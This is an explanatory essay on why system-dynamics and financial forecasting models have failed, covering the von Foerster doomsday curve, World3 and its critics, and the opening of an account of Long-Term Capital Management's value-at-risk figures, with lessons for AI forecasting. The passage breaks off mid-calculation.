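# What failed system-dynamics and financial models teach AI risk modelers

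## How quantitative forecasts are built and tested

A quantitative forecasting model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about some part of the world into numbers about its future. Governments use such models to plan for epidemics, banks use them to estimate how much they could lose, and researchers now use them to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability and what might follow. Some models fit a single curve to past data, while others simulate dozens or hundreds of interacting quantities. All rest on choices that their builders cannot fully check in advance, and several of the most famous have failed, or are reputed to have failed, in ways that people still argue over.

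### Stocks, flows and feedback

The engineer Jay Forrester developed system dynamics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1950s. It is a method for simulating change over time using two kinds of quantity, stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that accumulates, such as the water in a bathtub, and a flow is a rate that fills or drains a stock. In *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics*, Forrester (2009) compared them to a company's accounts, where the balance sheet lists stocks and the profit and loss statement lists the flows that change them. A feedback loop exists when the level of a stock affects its own flows, as when someone filling a glass watches the water rise and closes the tap.

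A system dynamics model is a long list of rules for how quantities change, which a computer applies one period at a time. Suppose a lake holds 1,000 tonnes of fish. Breeding and growth add 20 percent of the stock each year, and boats take out 100 tonnes. In the first year the lake gains 200 tonnes and loses 100, which leaves 1,100. The same rules give 1,220 tonnes after the second year and 1,364 after the third. The increase grows each year because a larger stock breeds more, which modelers call a reinforcing loop. A real lake also has a balancing loop, which works against the change. As fish crowd the water, each finds less food and growth slows. If the fishing fleet expands after good years but new boats take time to build, the catch can keep rising after the fish have begun to decline.

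People are bad at working out in their heads how inflows and outflows change a total. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) describes a test in which MIT graduate students saw a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and had to sketch the water level. Only 36 percent got it right, even though the task had no feedback loops or delays. Many drew a level that copied the shape of the inflow, but a tub keeps filling as long as more water enters than leaves, even while the inflow is falling.

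Simulation can also produce results the modeler did not expect. Forrester once added a free and perfectly effective job-training program to a model of a city, and unemployment in the model rose. Employers had stopped training people themselves, the newly skilled workers pushed others out of skilled jobs, and the program's fame drew unemployed people from other cities. When Forrester showed this to a group from Boston business and politics, one of them remarked that Detroit had the country's best job-training program and its fastest-rising unemployment. The anecdote is suggestive but weak evidence. A simulation only shows what follows from the rules the modeler wrote down, which may not describe a real city.

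### Growth that looks alike at the start

Many disputed forecasts are about growth. Under exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage each year, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. Under superexponential growth, the percentage rises too, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Limited growth follows an S-shaped curve, which looks nearly exponential at first and then levels off toward a ceiling.

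The table follows three imaginary stocks that start at 100 and grow by 10 percent in the first year. The exponential stock keeps growing by 10 percent a year. The superexponential stock's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. The limited stock's growth rate falls toward zero as the stock nears a ceiling of 400.

| Year | Exponential | Superexponential | Limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
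| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 133 | 137 | 132 |
| 6 | 177 | 212 | 169 |
| 12 | 314 | 1,966 | 248 |

In year 3 the three values are within 4 percent of each other, so an observer whose measurements might be off by 5 percent could not tell which rule applied. By year 12 the largest is about eight times the smallest.

A single process can also shift from one pattern to another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes an idealized case in which AI systems help build their successors. Progress is exponential while humans do all the research, and becomes superexponential as AI shortens each round of improvement. It returns to exponential once the rounds cannot get any shorter, then flattens near a ceiling.

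In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a well-known superexponential forecast, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They fitted a curve to nearly 2,000 years of world population estimates, and the curve reached infinity in late 2026. Their formula divides 179 billion by the number of years left until doomsday, raised to the power 0.99, so each doubling of the population uses up about half the time remaining. It matched the historical estimates with a typical error of about 7 percent and continued to do well after publication. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University titled a note in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the projections began to falter only around 1993. For 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion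 people, but the actual population was under 8 billion. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster and his colleagues had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

### Parameters, structure and the testing of models

A parameter is a number in a model, such as the 20 percent growth rate of the fish. A structural assumption is a choice about the form of the equations, such as that fish breed at the same rate however crowded the lake becomes. Von Foerster's team estimated three parameters from the data: the date of doomsday, the power and the 179 billion. Their structural assumption was that a larger population always grows at a faster rate, so no choice of date or scale could have made the curve level off. Modelers look for such weaknesses through sensitivity analysis, changing a model's inputs or equations to see how far its output moves. They can change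 a parameter in seconds, but changing the structure may require writing a different model.

Calibration is the choosing of parameters so that a model reproduces known data. Validation is a test against evidence that the modeler did not use to build the model. One form of it is the backtest, a comparison of a model's past forecasts with what then happened. (How many forecasts a backtest needs became a serious problem for banks.)

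Calibration and validation are easy to confuse. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes hydrologists who split their data in two, tuned a model on one part and tested it on the other. The model usually failed to match the second part, so the hydrologists adjusted it again, which made the second part calibration data too. The article also cites a review of five studies in which researchers checked groundwater models' forecasts years later. None of the models had predicted accurately, typically because the builders had misunderstood the system or because it had changed in ways they did not foresee.

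Oreskes and colleagues would rather drop the word "validation", since even a successful test cannot prove a model true. Two errors may cancel each other, and more than one model can produce the same output. But they accept that a model becomes more credible as it passes a greater number and variety of tests.

The stocks in the table show how two models can fit the same past data but produce different forecasts. An observer in year 3 could calibrate both the exponential rule and the limited rule to the same slightly noisy record. For year 30, the exponential rule gives 1,745 and the limited rule gives less than 400.

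*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) compares two curves fitted to the time horizons of 15 leading AI models, as measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, here 50 percent. METR had fitted an exponential curve that doubles every seven months. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the same data, which end in November 2025, and found that the curve's steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. The S-curve fitted better by their measure, but that measure gives most weight to the few newest and strongest systems, while METR's treats equal percentage errors alike. They did not offer the S-curve as a forecast, and they conceded that the data could not rule out either continued exponential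 growth or a leveling off.

Those two curves differ in structure, but parameters alone can cause the same problem. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a single epidemic model to Spain's COVID-19 cases from March 1 to March 29, 2020. The model reproduced the record well, but the data allowed parameter values that led to opposite futures. In some the epidemic flattened, and in others it kept growing exponentially at a slower rate. The lockdown brought cases to a peak in only 26 percent of these futures. Better data would not have solved the problem, because the forecasts still diverged when Castro and colleagues fitted the model to the growing phase of error-free data generated from the model itself.

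### Rare events, joint failures and overconfidence

Many models give a spread of outcomes instead of a single number, and the shape of that spread matters most at its edges. The normal curve is the bell shape that arises when many small, independent influences add up, as with adult height. Its width is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. About 68 percent of cases fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 percent within two. Beyond that, the curve drops extremely fast. Extreme outcomes are far more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, which drops more slowly.

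If a fund's daily returns follow a normal curve, they fall more than two standard deviations below average on one trading day in 44, and more than four on one day in about 31,600, or once in 126 years. If the two-deviation loss is just as frequent but the curve has a heavy tail, in which a loss twice as large is eight times rarer, the four-deviation loss comes on one day in about 350, or every 17 months. A year of records might contain no such day under either assumption, so the ordinary days give a modeler little help in choosing between them.

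Correlation is a number between minus one and one that describes how closely two quantities move together. If two loans each have a 10 percent chance of default and the borrowers' fortunes are unrelated, both loans fail in one case out of 100. If the same misfortune always ruins both borrowers, both loans fail in ten cases out of 100. The average number of defaults is the same, but a lender who can survive one default and not two is ten times as likely to fail. Correlations also change, and things that look weakly related in ordinary times can go extremely wrong together. This tendency, called tail dependence, was central to the later argument over mortgage securities.

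A forecaster is overconfident when their ranges are too narrow, or their probabilities too extreme, for how often they are right. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 90 percent chance, about 90 should happen. If only 70 do, the forecaster was overconfident. A single outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was overconfident. Spain's epidemic peaked around April 18, but this does not make the 26 percent forecast wrong, and the government had also tightened the lockdown on March 30. Events that happen once or never have no long record to check.

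A modeler's reported range may also leave out the largest source of error. Von Foerster's team put an error margin of five and a half years on the date of doomsday. That margin assumed the formula was right and covered only how precisely the data fixed its parameters, so it left out model uncertainty, the chance that the model itself is wrong.

### Failure, misuse and misreporting

People may say a model "failed" because it did badly at its stated purpose, because someone used it for a different purpose, or because readers misreported its results. The remedy depends on which of these happened. In the first case, the model needs better equations or wider error margins, but even a sound model can be misused or misreported.

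In *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, Edmonds and Gershenson (2013) traced many of the problems with models in government to misuse. Their examples include the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which black and white counters on a grid move whenever too few of their neighbors match them. The counters end up in separate blocks even when the rule requires only about 30 percent of neighbors to match. Schelling had shown that segregation does not require strong prejudice. But the model did not represent any measured city, and it had never been tested as a way to forecast the makeup of real neighborhoods.

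The doomsday paper is harder to classify because its curve failed, but journalists may also have misreported it. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argued that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected society to develop a control on its own numbers, a "people-stat", well before 2026. The exact day was certainly a joke, since November 13 was von Foerster's birthday. On Rocha's reading, journalists who announce that the prophecy failed are misreporting a warning about what would happen if nothing changed. But the paper also stated that doomsday could be predicted to within about ten years, and its curve did stop matching population growth.

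Critics have made one or more of these charges in four well-known cases. World3, the system dynamics model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, simulated how a growing population and economy might reach the planet's physical limits. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that relied on statistical models of risk, lost most of its capital in 1998. In the 2000s banks and rating agencies used the Gaussian copula, a formula for how risks combine, to estimate how many mortgages would default together. Banks also calculated each day how much they might lose, and in 2007 and 2008 many had losses above that figure far more often than their models predicted.

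Similar questions apply to four kinds of forecast that researchers now make about AI. Timelines models estimate when AI will reach a given ability, such as matching the best human programmers. Takeoff models estimate how quickly AI will far exceed human ability once it automates its own research. Compute forecasts project how much computing power AI developers will have. Catastrophe estimates give a probability that AI will cause human extinction or a disaster of comparable scale.

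## World3 and The Limits to Growth

In 1970 Jay Forrester attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, economists and industrialists who thought the world's problems were too entangled to solve one at a time. On the flight home he sketched a system dynamics model of the whole world. Within weeks he had a working version, World2, which he published in the book *World Dynamics* (1971). Dennis Meadows, a former student of Forrester's, assembled a team at MIT to build a larger model for the Club, named World3. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results to general readers. It concluded that if current trends continued, growth would end within a hundred years, most probably in a sudden decline of both population and industry. Brian Hayes, who took World3 apart and rebuilt it for his *American Scientist* column "Computation and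 the Human Predicament" (2012), reports that the book has sold 10 million copies.

### Five sectors and two growth loops

World3 has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Growth in the model comes from two reinforcing loops. A larger population has more babies, who grow up and have babies of their own. More industrial capital, the modelers' term for factories and machines, produces more goods, including new factories and machines. Both population and capital grow exponentially as long as births exceed deaths and investment exceeds wear.

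The sectors also affect each other. Industry supplies tractors and fertilizer, which raise harvests, and better-fed people live longer. But industry also uses up ores and fuels, and extracting each tonne takes more capital as the remaining deposits get poorer. Factories and farms release pollution, which shortens lives and damages crops. Families want fewer children as industrial output per person rises, though this takes a generation or two.

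Every quantity in World3 is a world average. One stock represents all nonrenewable resources, from coal to copper, and another represents all long-lived pollutants, such as lead, mercury and pesticides. The model has no countries, so it cannot show a famine in one region and a surplus in another.

Hayes counted about 150 equations in World3. Only 12 calculate stocks, and 21 calculate flows. Bookkeeping constrains these 33, since a population, for example, can change only through births and deaths. The rest describe influences, such as the effect of health spending on lifespan, and the modelers could give them almost any form. They also had to supply more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. Life expectancy depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding. The model multiplies the four effects together and keeps the result between 20 and 80 years. The team could as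 easily have added them. If health services vanished, adding would only remove their benefit, but multiplying could push life expectancy down to the 20-year minimum.

The team had almost no evidence for some influences. Nobody had measured how worldwide pollution affects life expectancy, so Meadows and colleagues drew a curve by judgment. They assumed that ten times the pollution level at the time would have almost no effect and a hundred times would have a great one. They tried several other curves, found that the overall pattern of growth and decline stayed the same, and kept the curve they thought most accurate. They argued that the structure of the feedback loops mattered far more than the exact numbers.

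### Two routes to collapse

The "standard run", which made the book famous, covers 1900 to 2100. It assumes no great change in human values or in how the world's population and economy had worked for the hundred years before the book. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, roughly as it did in reality. In 1970 about 95 percent of the original resources remain, enough to last 250 years at that year's rate of use.

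But resource use keeps growing, and at 4 percent a year a 250-year supply lasts only about 60 years. In the standard run, mining takes more and more capital as deposits run down, which leaves less to invest elsewhere. Eventually new investment cannot replace the machines that wear out, and industry shrinks. Farming shrinks too, because it has come to depend on fertilizer, pesticides and fuel. Population continues to rise for a while, since many young people have yet to become parents, and then falls as food and medical care run short.

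Meadows and colleagues then doubled the model's initial resources in case they had underestimated them. If use grows 4 percent a year, doubling a supply that would last 250 years at constant use adds only about 16 years. In the model, the extra resources let industry grow until it releases pollution faster than nature can absorb it. Harvests fall, deaths rise abruptly, and the economy still uses up most of the doubled stock.

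The team then added other remedies, most starting in 1975. Recycling cut the new material needed for each unit of output by three quarters, and pollution controls cut the pollution from each unit by the same share.

| Change to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Doubled resources | Pollution |
| Doubled resources and recycling | Pollution |
| Doubled resources, recycling and pollution controls | Food shortage |
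| Doubled resources, recycling, pollution controls and doubled farm yields | Pollution |
| Doubled resources, recycling, pollution controls and perfect birth control | Food shortage, a decade or two later |
| All of these measures together | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution, all at once |

World3 overshoots its limits because its feedback arrives late. A baby takes about 15 years to become a parent, and some pollutants take 20 years to cause disease. Growth alone would not produce a crash, since without such delays a population could slow as it neared its limit and settle just below it. Meadows and colleagues compared growth under these delays to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, where the only safe course is to slow down. In their simulations, society could avoid collapse by deliberately stopping the growth of both population and capital, and they recommended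 this policy.

### What the book predicted

*The Limits to Growth* includes a table of known reserves that is probably the source of the common claim that it forecast the exhaustion of oil, gold and other resources by 2000. In the table, gold would last 11 years at the then-current rate of use, 9 years if use kept growing at its recent pace, and 29 years with the same growth if reserves were five times larger. For petroleum, the figures were 31, 20 and 50 years. A reader who took only the figures for growing use and known reserves would conclude that gold would run out around 1980 and oil around 1990.

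The table was simple arithmetic, and Meadows and colleagues wrote that real supplies would depend on prices, mining technology and substitutes. When they modeled these factors for chromium, the supply lasted 125 years, compared with 95 years in the simple calculation with growing use. In the standard run, resources run out around the middle of the 21st century. The book forecast that most of the important resources would be extremely costly in 100 years. But some of its wording invited readers to mistake the table for a forecast, such as the statement that copper "would actually last only 21 years at the present rate of growth".

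It is hard to say whether *The Limits to Growth* made predictions. Meadows and colleagues wrote that none of their graphs was a prediction, and they left off the vertical scales to discourage readers from extracting numbers. They wanted to find the system's "behavior mode", or whether it would level off, oscillate or collapse. They compared this to knowing that a ball thrown upward will slow down and fall, without knowing how high it will go. Yet after the standard run they wrote that, without major change, "population and industrial growth will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". They added that they had made the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case.

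The disclaimers rule out some criticisms, such as a complaint that the population in a particular year was wrong. But the pattern of collapse was still a forecast, though a conditional one, and it needed evidence. People know how a thrown ball behaves because they have watched many of them, but nobody had watched an industrial world reach its limits.

In the 1970s Forrester also advised a congressional committee that cutting investment in industry and food production would help slow population growth. Hayes thought the book's message about limits deserved a hearing, but he argued that such a painful policy demands a high standard of proof. He called the model "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument". In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique published by the RAND Corporation, Allen (1975) likewise concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated the model's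 value to policymakers.

Hayes asked why governments trust climate models and not World3. Both kinds of model add up flows over time, depend on feedback and look decades ahead. But hundreds of researchers have worked on climate models for decades, using carefully checked measurements and well-understood physics. About a dozen people built World3 in a year or two, with rough data and no statistical analysis of its errors. Societies also follow less reliable laws than physical systems do. Climate modelers have a harder job in one respect, because people expect precise numbers from them, such as a 1 percent change in the average global temperature.

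### Nordhaus against World2

The economist William Nordhaus published the best-known attack, "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data", in 1973. He targeted World2 because the full equations of World3 were not yet generally available. He complained that Forrester had not taken any of the model's 43 variables, or any of the relationships between them, from data or empirical studies.

Nordhaus explained the main objections in plainer terms in an interview with Oltmans (1974), in *On Growth*. World2 assumed that population grows faster as people become richer, although almost every study had found the opposite. It also had no technical progress, so a given amount of labor, capital, land and resources always yielded the same output. Output per unit of input had actually risen by 1.5 to 3 percent a year for a century. World2 had no prices either, and Nordhaus said that in the model "People are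 just dumb lemmings". When a real resource becomes scarce, its price goes up, and companies use less of it, recycle it or switch to something else.

Nordhaus tested the population assumption by building a simplified version of World2 in which the population stayed constant or shrank slightly. This version produced unprecedented affluence instead of collapse. He also objected to World2's size. He thought its builders had no hope of understanding a model with 43 nonlinear relationships, and he preferred models of one or two equations.

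Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had misread the population equations. Nordhaus had plotted birth rates against national income for several countries and compared them with a curve from World2, which fit them badly. But that curve showed the effect of material living standards alone, with food, crowding and pollution held constant. In real countries, all four change together. When Forrester ran the complete model, its birth rates changed with income roughly as the real ones did.

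Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the world models, retold this exchange in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018) and concluded that Nordhaus had not understood Forrester's method. Forrester had a good case on the birth rates, because a single equation from a model is not a forecast of what the whole model will do. But a rough resemblance is weak support for a model whose builders already knew that richer countries have fewer births. Nordhaus also argued that doubling both the blast furnaces and the ore fields in World2 would quadruple iron output. Bardi answered, less convincingly, that the other equations would correct this, but he did not show that they do.

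The population objection fits World3 less well than World2, because families in World3 want fewer children as industry grows. The complaint about missing technical progress applies to both models. Meadows and colleagues had left out a general technology variable on purpose. They argued that birth control pills, high-yield grains and offshore oil rigs affect different parts of the world system, so a modeler must add each one separately.

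### How a quarter of 1 percent changes the outcome

Three members of the original team published an updated book, *Beyond the Limits*, in 1992. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, found that the book's model had nearly the same structure as the original. This time he set out to show which assumptions produced the decline, using equations simple enough to solve by hand.

He began with a standard formula from economics for a country's or the world's output:

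Y = H × L^0.6 × R^0.1 × T^0.1 × K^0.2

Y is output, L is labor, R is the flow of natural resources, T is land, K is capital and H is the level of technology. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when its input grows by 1 percent, so 1 percent more labor yields about 0.6 percent more output.

Suppose technology improves by h percent a year, population and labor grow by n percent, and the use of resources shrinks by m percent as the stock runs down. Land does not change. Capital stays in a fixed proportion to output, so both grow at the same rate, G. Adding up the contributions gives:

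G = h + 0.6n − 0.1m + 0.2G

Moving the last term to the left leaves 0.8G = h + 0.6n − 0.1m. Output per person grows at the rate g, which is G minus n. Subtracting 0.8n from both sides gives:

0.8g = h − 0.2n − 0.1m

The two negative terms are the drag on living standards as more people share the same land and a dwindling supply of resources. Nordhaus assumed that population grows by 1 percent a year and resource use shrinks by 0.5 percent, so the drag is 0.2 plus 0.05, or 0.25 percent. People become steadily richer if technology improves faster than that, and steadily poorer if it improves more slowly.

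With no technical progress, as in World3, output per person falls by about 0.3 percent a year, or 27 percent in a century. In developed countries, progress had historically run at 1 to 2 percent a year. At 1 percent, output per person grows to about two and a half times its starting level in a century, and at 2 percent it grows almost ninefold. Whether output per person declines or keeps growing therefore depends on the rate of technical progress, which the World3 team had fixed at zero.

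Nordhaus's formula has its own structural assumption, that an economy can keep growing with almost no metal or fuel if it has enough capital, labor and technology. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the supply of resources cuts output by only about 7 percent, and halving it again cuts another 7 percent. If every car and every loaf of bread needs some minimum amount of material, the formula is wrong and the drag on output grows as resources dwindle. The calculation also leaves out pollution and assumes that the past pace of invention will continue.

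Nordhaus acknowledged that the outcome depends on facts about substitution and invention that theory cannot settle. He thought critics would be going too far if they called the pessimistic scenario impossible. He also warned that prices can signal that something is running out but cannot prevent it. The calculation shows that the collapse in World3 followed from a contestable assumption about technology, but it does not prove that growth can continue.

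### Why the team's own tests missed this

Nordhaus found four "lethal conditions" in the model, any of which is enough to end growth unless technology keeps improving in the right way. In the model, production depends on a resource that runs out and has no substitute, and food depends on a fixed amount of land. Population grows whenever incomes rise above subsistence, and pollution builds up in proportion to output until it crosses a catastrophic threshold.

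Meadows and colleagues concluded from many tests that growth followed by collapse appeared "under all the assumptions we have tested so far". But when they doubled the resources or the farm yields, they raised a limit but kept it fixed. Similarly, their pollution controls cut the pollution from each unit of output to a quarter only once, in 1975. Output that grows by 7 percent a year, as world industry did in the 1960s, quadruples in about 20 years, which cancels the whole improvement. If the pollution from each unit instead fell by about 7 percent every year, total pollution would stay roughly flat however long that growth continued. None of the runs in the table above included that kind of continuing progress.

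Meadows and colleagues had grounds to doubt that technical progress of that kind was possible. At one sugar plant they cited, removing the first 30 percent of the organic waste cost less than a dollar a pound, while removing the last few percent cost $60 a pound. Costs that rise like this could eventually halt the improvement. But that is a reason to model technical progress and its costs, which the runs did not do.

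Other critics focused on the numbers. In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex published a rebuttal, *Models of Doom*. According to *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025), the rebuttal's two main charges were that the World3 team had chosen pessimistic parameters and that small changes to a few of them could turn collapse into growth. The Sussex group also argued that starting the simulation in 1850 instead of 1900 would move the collapse by about 20 years. Bardi replied that anyone who changes the starting year must also recalibrate the parameters to the historical record, or the model will no longer match the past. That is a fair reply to the 1850 test, but it doesn't address the finding that small parameter changes could turn collapse into growth.

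P. J. Vermeulen and D. C. J. de Jongh examined the parameters of World3 in 1976 and also found it very sensitive to small changes. This seems to contradict the team's statement that even large changes to the inputs rarely altered the pattern. Both findings can be true, because a sensitivity analysis shows only the effects of the changes someone tries, and a model with over 400 numbers allows far more combinations of changes than anyone could test.

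Nordhaus thought that untested combinations were only part of the problem. He wrote a model with only three equations, in which births rise with income, children later become workers, and each additional worker adds less to output. Depending on the parameters, its output grew smoothly, cycled regularly, or fluctuated without ever repeating. He therefore doubted that anyone, including the critics, fully understood how a model with 150 equations might behave.

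### Fifty years of data

Nordhaus reported that the baseline run in *Beyond the Limits* projected food production per person to peak in 1994 and then fall by 40 percent over three decades, and industrial production per person to peak around 2010. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, food supply per person rose over those decades instead. Meadows and colleagues had always said that the exact timing of events in their model was not meaningful, but the baseline run was also wrong about the direction of change in food per person.

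Other comparisons have been more favorable to the model. In 2008 the researcher Graham Turner compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the 1972 scenarios and found that the standard run fitted best. He reached the same conclusion in 2012 with another decade of data. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared data up to 2020 with the 2004 version of the model, World3-03, and found that two other scenarios fitted best. One assumes doubled resources and ends in a pollution crisis. In the other, "comprehensive technology", rapid innovation leads to a decline in industry late in the century but, as Guliyeva and colleagues describe it, no collapse.

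These comparisons cannot show that the world is on course for collapse, although supporters often cite them as evidence that it is. Nearly all of the data come from years in which the scenarios still had the world growing and closely resembled each other, as the exponential and limited stocks in the first section did. Of the two scenarios that Herrington found matched best, one leads to collapse and the other does not. Data up to 2020 count against scenarios that had already departed from the record, such as the one in which the world stabilized early, but they provide little evidence about which of the others will come true.

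*Recalibration of limits to growth*, published by Nebel, Kling and colleagues in 2023, went further and adjusted the model to fit the data. They selected 35 parameters of World3-03 and compared its output with eight data series covering up to 50 years. They had to use atmospheric carbon dioxide to represent all pollution, and fossil fuel use to represent all nonrenewable resources. A computer program varied each parameter in turn, kept the values that brought the model closest to the data, and repeated this until the fit barely improved.

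Their error measure is the typical gap between model and data, divided by the average of the data. A score of 0.02 means the model is usually off by about 2 percent. For industrial output, food, pollution, resources and services, they compared yearly growth rates instead of levels, so a score above 1 means the typical miss is larger than the average growth rate.

| Series | Standard run | Doubled resources | Recalibrated |
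|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | 0.806 | 1.546 | 0.474 |
| Food per person | 1.059 | 0.991 | 1.108 |
| Pollution | 0.675 | 0.387 | 0.337 |
| Nonrenewable resources | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.757 |
| Services per person | 0.929 | 1.010 | 0.619 |
| Human welfare | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.178 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.462 | 0.334 | 0.343 |
| Weighted total | 0.3318 | 0.3474 | 0.2719 |

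The recalibration cut the total error by 18 percent compared with the standard run, mostly through better fits for industrial output, pollution and services. The fits for food, resources and welfare worsened, and the error for welfare doubled. Population is the series the model reproduces best, with an almost perfect fit in all three columns. It therefore doesn't help in choosing between the standard run, where resource depletion causes the collapse, and the run with doubled resources, where pollution causes it.

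Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labor force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which would make the labor force larger than the working-age population. The time needed to convert land to urban and industrial use fell from ten years to about six months. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. The average life of industrial capital rose from 2 years to 15, the largest relative change, but 2 years is so short for steel mills and lathes that this may only have corrected a faulty starting value. The program minimized error, and nothing in the method kept it from using impossible values to do so. A parameter that has to leave its possible range to match the data may be compensating for a wrong equation.

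In the recalibrated model, industrial output peaks at about the time of publication, and an interconnected collapse still follows between 2024 and 2030 because resources run short. Pollution peaks about 50 years later than in the standard run. (Guliyeva and colleagues misread this as a 50-year delay in the collapse itself.) Nebel and colleagues repeated the procedure with different starting values and different weights for the eight series. The best parameters changed each time but the collapse remained, which they took as a sign of robustness. However, every repetition used the same equations, so the procedure could not test the structural assumptions that Nordhaus had questioned. Nebel and colleagues also used all of the data for calibration, leaving none for validation.

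Nebel and colleagues warned against relying on the timing of the peaks, because resources and pollution, the two possible causes of collapse, are also the hardest sectors to compare with data. They considered the model's relationships valid only while the curves are rising, since people and institutions would reorganize during a collapse. Meadows and colleagues had made a similar point in 1972, writing that any validity in World3 ended at the point where growth stops, before the collapse that made the model famous.

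Nebel and colleagues saw possible early signs of a turning point. A UN index of human development began to fall in 2019, an education index fell in 2021, and in 2020 the world's death rate rose for the first time since 1964. These changes coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, and Nebel and colleagues noted that World3 cannot represent short-term shocks of this kind.

Data from the years since publication are the first that were not used to fit the model. The recalibrated model has world manufacturing output peaking in about 2023, but output grew in both 2024 and 2025, according to the UN Industrial Development Organization. World population reached about 8.3 billion in 2026 by the UN's projections and was still rising. The predicted window does not end until 2030, but the growth in manufacturing counts against the forecast more than the growth in population does, because in World3 the population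 keeps rising for some years after industry starts to shrink.

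## Long-Term Capital Management's collapse in 1998

The risk model of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) failed within a few weeks, whereas World3's forecast covers more than a century and is still open to debate. LTCM was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and wealthy people. John Meriwether, a celebrated bond trader, founded it with colleagues from the investment bank Salomon Brothers, and it began trading in 1994. The partners included Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for a method of pricing options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price.

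The sociologist Donald MacKenzie drew on interviews with the fund's partners and their competitors for *Arbitrage* (2006). He reports that investors earned 42.8 percent after fees in 1995 and 40.8 percent in 1996. The fund lost 44 percent of its capital in August 1998 and was close to bankruptcy by late September.

### A bet on a shrinking gap

LTCM looked for pairs of similar assets with different prices, bought the cheaper asset in each pair and bet against the other. Traders call this a convergence trade. One common version uses US government bonds. Investors pay slightly more for the newest 30-year bond because it is easiest to resell, and this premium usually fades once the government issues a newer one.

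Suppose the newest bond costs $100 and yields 6 percent a year, while a nearly identical older bond costs $98.63 and yields 6.1 percent. A fund buys $1 billion of the older bond and sells short a similar amount of the newest one, meaning it borrows the newest bond, sells it and must return it later. If interest rates rise, both bonds lose value. The fund loses money on the older bond but gains about as much on the newest one, because it can now buy that bond back for less. Its profit therefore depends on the gap between the two prices. If the gap closes, the fund sells the older bond, buys back the newest one and keeps about $14 million.

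A gain of $14 million is only 1.4 percent of $1 billion, so the fund borrows to increase its return. Its leverage is the ratio of its assets to its own capital. At 25 to 1, the fund puts up $40 million and borrows $960 million, which makes the $14 million a 35 percent return on its capital before interest and other costs. But if the gap in yields doubles to 0.2 percentage points, the fund loses roughly a third of its capital, and a 4 percent loss on the assets would eliminate all of it.

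MacKenzie describes one of LTCM's trades, a $5 billion bet involving interest-rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. The fund committed $100 million to $125 million of its own capital, so its leverage was between 40 and 50 to 1. The trade made $35 million within eight months, which was 0.7 percent of the position but 28 to 35 percent of the capital.

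In August 1997 the fund held $126 billion of assets on $6.7 billion of capital, a leverage of 19 to 1. It returned $2.7 billion to its investors that December. This left less capital against a similar amount of assets, and in early 1998 its leverage was about 27 to 1. Jacobs (1999) put the figure at 250 to 1 by counting derivatives, such as swaps, at their nominal value. That exaggerates the danger, because the two sides of a swap exchange only the interest on the nominal sum.

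For comparison with the lower figure, leverage at the five largest investment banks averaged 27 to 1 at the end of 1998. As the finance newsletter Capital Gains points out, leverage of 10 to 1 on closely matched bonds is much safer than 2 to 1 on stocks or crude oil. LTCM's safety therefore depended on how far the price gaps it bet on could widen, and how many could widen at once.

### How the fund measured its risk

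Like the large banks, LTCM summarized its risk as value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only a stated share of the time, such as one day in a hundred. In *Value-at-Risk*, the hedge fund manager Stephen Rahl gives the fund's figures, which he takes from Jorion's *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* (2000).

LTCM put the standard deviation of its daily gains and losses at $45 million. Under a normal curve, one day in a hundred is more than 2.33 standard deviations below average. Leaving out the small average gain, the daily value at risk is:

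2.33 × $45 million = $105 million

A month has about 21 trading days, but good and bad days partly cancel, so the monthly standard deviation is much less than 21 times the daily one. If each day's result is independent of the others, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days:

Month: $45 million × √21 = $206 million

Year: $45 million × √252 = $714 million

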